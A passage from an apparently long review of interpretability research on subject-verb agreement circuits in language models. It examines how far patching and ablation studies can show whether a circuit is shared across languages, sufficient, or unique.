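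Among the languages that conjugate, the correlation under minimal-pair recovery averaged 0.59, with a standard deviation of 0.32. For the third person singular against the plural, the contrast closest to "key" and "keys", it was 0.54 in one direction and 0.56 in the other. The heads therefore overlap substantially but far from completely. If most scores in a map are close to zero, one or two shared strong heads can produce a high correlation even when the weaker heads differ. The maps also ignore the sign, so a head that helps in one language and hinders in another counts as similar.

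With target-logit recovery, languages that conjugate verbs resembled one another more than they resembled languages that don't. In all six models, English moved closer to the conjugating languages in contrasts where the English verb changes, although the shift was small in Mistral and Llama 2. Gidi and colleagues conclude that models share heads when languages require the same grammatical operation.

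Noise could explain some of this. When the verb stays the same, changing the pronoun has less effect on its logit, so there is less for a patch to restore. The maps may then be mostly random variation, which would not correlate with other maps. The low similarity among the non-conjugating languages also fits this explanation. Comparing maps from two separate sets of prompts in the same language would show how reliable each map is.

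They also compared what the shared heads attend to, by dividing each head's attention between the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else. The average similarity between languages was 0.93, but a high score does not establish that two heads do the same job. On average, heads in conjugating languages gave 29% of their attention to the pronoun and 69% to the other tokens, compared with 18% and 76% in non-conjugating languages. Even these two average profiles would have a cosine similarity of about 0.98.

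The prompts also limit the conclusions. "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he" names the task and puts the pronoun directly before the verb. If the verb form is a single token, the pronoun is the last token of the prompt, and no head has to carry its number past another noun. The heads that Gidi and colleagues found may therefore differ from those a model uses for "The keys to the cabinet", particularly since earlier work found different patterns for short and long distances. A model might also complete the prompt using what it learned from verb tables, and may handle agreement in ordinary text differently.

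Gidi and colleagues filtered out unsuitable verbs and failed prompts, which left five of the original 34 languages without enough prompts in any model. If models use less consistent methods where they perform badly, dropping the failed prompts would make languages look more alike than they are.

### Units that respond to errors

Kryvosheieva and colleagues covered more languages, but most of their evidence is correlational. They compared pairs of complete sentences, one grammatical and one not. Each unit they studied is one coordinate of the residual stream after one layer. For each grammatical phenomenon, they selected the 1% of units whose activation size at the end of the sentence differed most between the two versions. By then the wrong verb has already appeared, so these units may respond to the error without contributing to the model's prediction of the verb.

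The English experiments covered seven models and 67 phenomena. Different tests of subject-verb agreement shared 40% of their selected units on average. These tests shared 23% with tests of other kinds of agreement, such as that between "these" and "books", and 7% with tests of phenomena unrelated to agreement. The expected overlap between two random selections is 1%.

The comparison across languages used only Gemma-3-4B. Across 1,586 pairs from 57 languages, language pairs with more similar syntax shared more units for subject-verb agreement, with a rank correlation of 0.46. In a wider set of 90 languages, the overlap ranged from zero between Tamil and Breton to 72% between Serbo-Croatian and Czech. Serbo-Croatian and Czech also have many similar words and word endings, so the correlation alone does not show that syntax is responsible.

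The causal evidence comes from English. Kryvosheieva and colleagues set the selected units to zero and tested the models on held-out sentences. Averaged over all 67 phenomena, accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 when they zeroed random units. The average fall was 20.9 points in Gemma but only 0.8 in DeepSeek. They did not test whether units shared by two languages are important in both. They could do so by selecting units with Czech sentences, removing them, and measuring agreement in Serbo-Croatian.

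Gidi and colleagues' patches provide causal evidence about each language separately, but they compared languages by correlating the maps. Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested sharing more directly by using a direction from one language to change the verb in another, though they did this for only one pair of languages.

### What recurs and what varies

Some searches find large sets of heads. In *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, Africa (2025) ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small by the effect of patching them, then added them to the circuit one by one, replacing the outputs of all the other heads with values from random prompts. For prompts with one singular name, such as "Alice", 12 heads reached 65% accuracy, compared with 70% for the full model. For plural subjects such as "Alice and Bob", 23 heads reached only 53%, barely better than guessing, while the full model reached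 88%. A setting that combined plurals, negation, past tense and other variations required 125 heads. Africa warns against drawing conclusions from the weak circuits, because adding heads one at a time can miss groups of heads that only work together.

The table compares these results with those for the circuits above. The tests differ at least as much as the models.

| Study | Model | What it found | Main test |
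|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | pythia-1b | one main head and 18 neurons | change the circuit, leave the rest intact |
| Ferrando and Costa-jussà | three Gemma models | one main head in each | restore one component at a time |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | about 200 neurons | average all other neurons |
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M | under 100 features and error terms | average all other components |
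| Africa | GPT-2 Small | 12 to 125 heads | replace all other heads |

The best-supported similarity is between pythia-1b and the Gemma models. In each, one head at the last token has the largest effect on the verb, and later MLP neurons turn its signal into a preference for one verb form. The head's location varies between models, and it varied even across the ten versions of pythia-410m. A single dominant head may not be universal, because blocking attention in any one layer of BERT had almost no effect on agreement.

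Studies also repeatedly find that one direction separates singular from plural. This is partly because they contrast two averages, and the difference between two averages is always a single direction. The more informative findings are that the rest of the head's output hardly matters in pythia-1b and that the English direction also works for Spanish in Gemma. Spanish verbs distinguish three persons as well as two numbers, so a model may need several directions to choose among all six forms. Gidi and colleagues built contrasts that could test this, but they compared the locations of heads and not the directions in which the heads write.

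The number of neurons is the hardest result to compare, because researchers tested the 18 neurons in pythia-1b and the 200 in Llama so differently. Researchers would have to run the same test on both models, with the same sentences and target score, to find out whether Llama spreads agreement over more neurons.

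## What the same behaviour leaves undetermined

The circuits in the last two sections explain why a model prefers "is" to "are" on particular sets of prompts. Several rules can produce the same preferences on those prompts, and several mechanisms can implement the same rule.

### Rules that agree on the test sentences

After "The key to the cabinets", a model prefers "is" whether it matches the verb to the subject or to the first noun. "Near the cabinets, the key" separates the two rules, because its first noun is plural and its subject is singular. But other wrong rules pass both tests. One matches the verb to the first noun that doesn't follow a preposition, and it fails only on sentences such as "When the guards leave, the doctor".

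| Prompt | Match the subject | Match the first noun | Match the first noun not after a preposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinets | is | is | is |
| Near the cabinets, the key | is | are | is |
| When the guards leave, the doctor | is | are | are |

In the main template that Yao and colleagues used, the subject is always the first noun, so those prompts cannot distinguish between the first two rules, but their prompts beginning "At the office" can. If pythia-1b matched the verb to the first noun, it would use the number of "office" and prefer the same verb form in both prompts of a pair, so swapping the circuit's activations would not reverse its preference. But the swap worked about as well as usual. Testing more varied sentences can eliminate more rules in this way, but no finite set of sentences can eliminate all of them.

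Even a complete list of a model's verb choices would not determine its mechanism. In one network, a head could copy the subject's number from "key" directly to the last token. In another, one head could copy it to "to", and a second head could copy it from there to the last token. Both networks always match the verb to the subject, so their verb choices can't distinguish them, but patching the residual stream at "to" would. Pythia-1b is a real example, since its leading head changed during training while the model still got nearly all pairs right.

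### Counting the explanations of a small network

Interventions might identify the mechanism when behaviour cannot. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Several algorithms can do this. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

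They first ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and kept those that made no errors. They then interpreted each one by listing the ways to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron so that the gates fitted the neurons' activations. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that carry each algorithm's intermediate values. They counted a match only if swapping those values between inputs always had the same effect on the output as it would in the algorithm.

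| What might be unique | Test | How many passed |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | it makes no errors on its own | 85 |
| The interpretation of a circuit | each neuron's activations fit its gate | 536 per circuit on average |
| The algorithm | swaps change the output as predicted | both of the two they tried |
| The algorithm's location | swaps change the output as predicted | 159 for the two algorithms together |

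One circuit can have many interpretations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if any value above 0.3 counts as "true", and AND if only values above 0.7 do. The network passes the activation on without rounding it, so neither cutoff is more correct, and the number of possible interpretations multiplies with each neuron that allows such a choice.

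There are probably fewer than 85 meaningfully different circuits, because Méloux and colleagues did not require the circuits to be minimal. Some may differ only by a connection that changes nothing. Two algorithms with different intermediate steps also both passed the swap test, and that result is harder to explain away.

No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700.

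### Whether the problem carries over, and whether it matters

One objection is that networks this small are a poor guide to language models, and some of the results support it. Language models learn far more tasks than these networks did, and networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate, at least up to four gates, presumably because they had less spare capacity.

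Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. However, those layers are only three neurons wide, so the part they searched was still toy-sized. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

Another objection is that an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour and let people control it. Wu, Geiger and colleagues relied partly on this argument in defending distributed alignment search. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results.

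How well this argument works depends on what the circuit is used for. Any faithful circuit is enough to predict whether a model will choose "is" or "are" in ordinary text. But an engineer who wants to disable agreement by deleting a head has to know whether a second head would carry the subject's grammatical number instead, and two circuits that predict the same verbs can differ on this point. Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. In the small networks, sparsity did not single out one explanation, and it is unclear why one extra neuron should disqualify an otherwise good candidate.

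### Circuits with little overlap in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for competing circuits in pretrained GPT-2. They learned a mask over the model's edges, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits. They tested each circuit by setting every other edge to zero. On name completion, two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges both chose the right name every time, although they shared only 96 edges. Two random circuits of those sizes would share about 46.

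The same pattern appeared for several kinds of agreement, though not for subject-verb agreement. When the task was to match a pronoun such as "themselves" to its noun in number, twenty searches produced circuits with an average of 621 edges and 95% accuracy, but only 10 edges occurred in all twenty circuits. Without the penalty, 26 edges occurred in all twenty.

These circuits only have to give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. A search that optimises for this may assemble a subnetwork that can do the task, instead of recovering how the model does it. A comparison by Chen and colleagues suggests this. With another mask-based method on name completion, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6% when the search rewarded only the right answer, and by 34% when it rewarded matching the model's full output. Chen and colleagues instead think that matching the full output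 forces the search to keep edges that have little to do with the task.

Their smallest circuit has three edges, which run from the embedding to the first MLP layer, then to head 7 in layer 10, then to the output. This circuit chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues had found that in the full model this head lowers the logits of the names it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, the head receives no input that could direct its attention, so it presumably attends to all tokens equally. It would then lower the repeated name's logit more than the other name's because the repeated name occurs twice. If so, the circuit gets the answer by counting names, while the full model relies mainly on heads that find the right name and copy it.

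### Different edges with the same function

Two circuits can differ in their edges and still perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested for this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy an earlier sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model should predict "D". The words in each prompt came either from one of four bands, grouped by how common the words are in Pythia's training text, or from a mixture weighted by frequency. The researchers made three sets of prompts for each of these five conditions and extracted one circuit per set from each model, for a total of 75 circuits.

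Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points. This could mean that the models process rare and common words differently. To test this, the researchers took the edges that all five conditions shared, added the edges that occurred in only one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4b, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the condition they came from and by 73 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original condition, so the added edges helped with copying in general.

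The circuits also had a common core of edges that occurred in at least three of the five conditions. In the four larger models, these edges kept at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. The edges shared by all five conditions alone kept just 14% in Pythia-1.4b. The common core does not directly contradict the near-absence of shared edges in GPT-2, because Chen and colleagues counted only edges that occurred in all twenty searches. But on their pronoun task, even without the penalty, each edge found appeared on average in only about three searches. It is an open question whether those circuits have a core of edges that occur in most searches.

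To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to copy a word from the prompt or give an answer from a memorised table. They kept the six models in which ablating attention heads damaged only the copying and ablating MLP layers damaged only the memorised answers. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This was an easy case because the two rules used separate parts of the model, and the tests might still miss a difference between two mechanisms that share most of their heads.

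They then extracted another 75 circuits for the choice between "is" and "are", using prompts with a distractor of the opposite number. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated searches on the same band. Edges specific to one band were 94% to 99% as helpful on the others, and the majority cores kept almost all the accuracy. In one model, Pythia-410m, circuits had a statistically significant advantage on their own band, but it was only 1.9 percentage points.

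The result suggests that rare and common nouns do not need different mechanisms, but these agreement prompts all had the same structure, so it does not cover other kinds of sentence. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes the opposite risk, that a search over all the examples of a task will merge different mechanisms into a single circuit when the model handles some examples differently from others. It proposes sorting the examples into groups that the model seems to process similarly, then searching within each group.

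These comparisons depend on ablating individual edges. The looser test described earlier keeps every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, so it treats two circuits with the same heads and MLP layers as identical even if their edges differ. It therefore cannot show whether the choice of edges matters.

Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons for the variation. The search may be unstable, several subgraphs of one mechanism may each be enough to produce the behaviour, or the model may contain several independent routes. They find direct support for the first two reasons but not the third. Ablating several circuits separately and together would test more directly for independent routes.

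### Varying the analysis instead of the prompts

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), a single-author preprint, reached a less reassuring conclusion from tests of one model, GPT-2 small, on one task, name completion. Mahale varied the search objective, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the output measure, the size threshold, the prompt template and the sample of prompts, taking every option from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

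Mahale wanted to know whether a circuit could serve as evidence in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires, and so used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers are responsible for the behaviour and how widely it is spread. Two analyses chosen at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41% of analyses) was that many components, mainly in early layers, are responsible. The next most common (28%) was that a few components, mainly in late layers, are responsible. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

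Differences in size explain much of this. About a third of the circuits had 10 edges, and more than a quarter had 10,000. Even if a circuit of 10,000 edges contained every edge of a circuit of 10, their overlap would be only 0.1%. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. The discovered circuits are more consistent than random ones, but two careful analysts could still easily disagree about where the behaviour is located. The sample is also lopsided, because one of the four output measures accounts for 52% of the analyses that produced a circuit.

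Mahale also compared the circuits example by example, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two circuits are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is how often this would happen by chance, given each circuit's accuracy. Kappa was 0.015, so knowing that one circuit was right on an example gave almost no information about whether another would be. Mahale takes this as evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable, contrary to what Bayat Makou and colleagues found.

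The disagreement arises partly because the two studies changed different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the inputs but not the method, which tests whether a model processes rare and common words differently. Mahale applied different methods to the same task, which tests whether two analysts would report the same circuit. A different ablation can change which components a circuit needs, as in the Tracr example earlier, so circuits from different analyses do not always contradict each other when they differ. Many of Mahale's circuits also perform the task poorly. Their accuracy ranged from 51%, about what guessing between two names would give, to 95%, depending on circuit size. By contrast, all the copying circuits in the four larger Pythia models kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

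The studies also used different standards for functional equivalence. The Pythia study relied mainly on average accuracy, which ranged from 88% to 96% in the four larger models. It also reports that pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, but unrelated errors could produce nearly the same figures. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time would agree on about 79% of examples by chance, and two that are each right 96% of the time would agree on about 92%. The studies' results may therefore be compatible, since circuits can be equally accurate on average and still fail on different examples.

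### Alternative groups of neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) starts from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz selected groups of 12 neurons in smaller pretrained models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

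The questions needed two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz took the neurons' activations from a run on a simpler question (who the main character is) and copied them into the run on the full question. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba") to the final one in 28 of 32 cases across three models. Patching 12 random neurons never did. Reversing the preference rarely required the whole group. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse the preference.

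Such subsets may not be separate mechanisms. Suppose the logit difference is 2 and four neurons can each lower it by 1.2. Any two of them together can reverse the answer, so the first two and the last two are alternatives, even if all four normally work together. This explanation would fit the results, because the neurons' effects roughly added up. Alternatives were also more common when the logit difference was small. They existed in 13 of 15 cases below 4 and in 4 of 13 cases above it, although Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the results.

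A further experiment used questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the logit difference by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The model depended on these neurons, but they apparently carried no information about the particular city, because their activations were nearly the same on every question. In a study of agreement, zeroing neurons that help predict any verb could similarly give the false impression that they encode number.

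### What a patching result can support

The weakest claim is that a component matters on the prompts tested. If it does, replacing its activation with one from a prompt whose subject has the opposite grammatical number should change the verb preference, while using one from a prompt with the same number should not. In pythia-1b, swapping the output of L13 H7 alone reverses the average preference. Finding no effect is weaker evidence than finding one, because another component may have compensated for the patch.

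Showing that a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour requires ablating everything outside it, and the result holds only for the ablation used. The swaps in pythia-1b cannot show sufficiency, because they left the rest of the model intact. The three-edge circuit in GPT-2 passes such a test with 86.7% accuracy, but it probably works differently from the full model.

To claim that a model follows a particular algorithm, researchers have to specify the intermediate steps and find interventions under which rival algorithms would give different results. The evidence is good on how pythia-1b carries the subject's number to the last token and turns it into a verb preference, but not on how it selects the subject over the distractor. The circuit is therefore not enough to tell whether the model identifies grammatical subjects or uses a simpler rule that picks out the same noun in these sentences.

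Claiming that a mechanism is the only one requires ruling out every alternative, and an exhaustive search of a tiny network found thousands of alternatives. The claim is already false for pythia-1b, where L15 H2 provides a second, weaker route for the subject's number.
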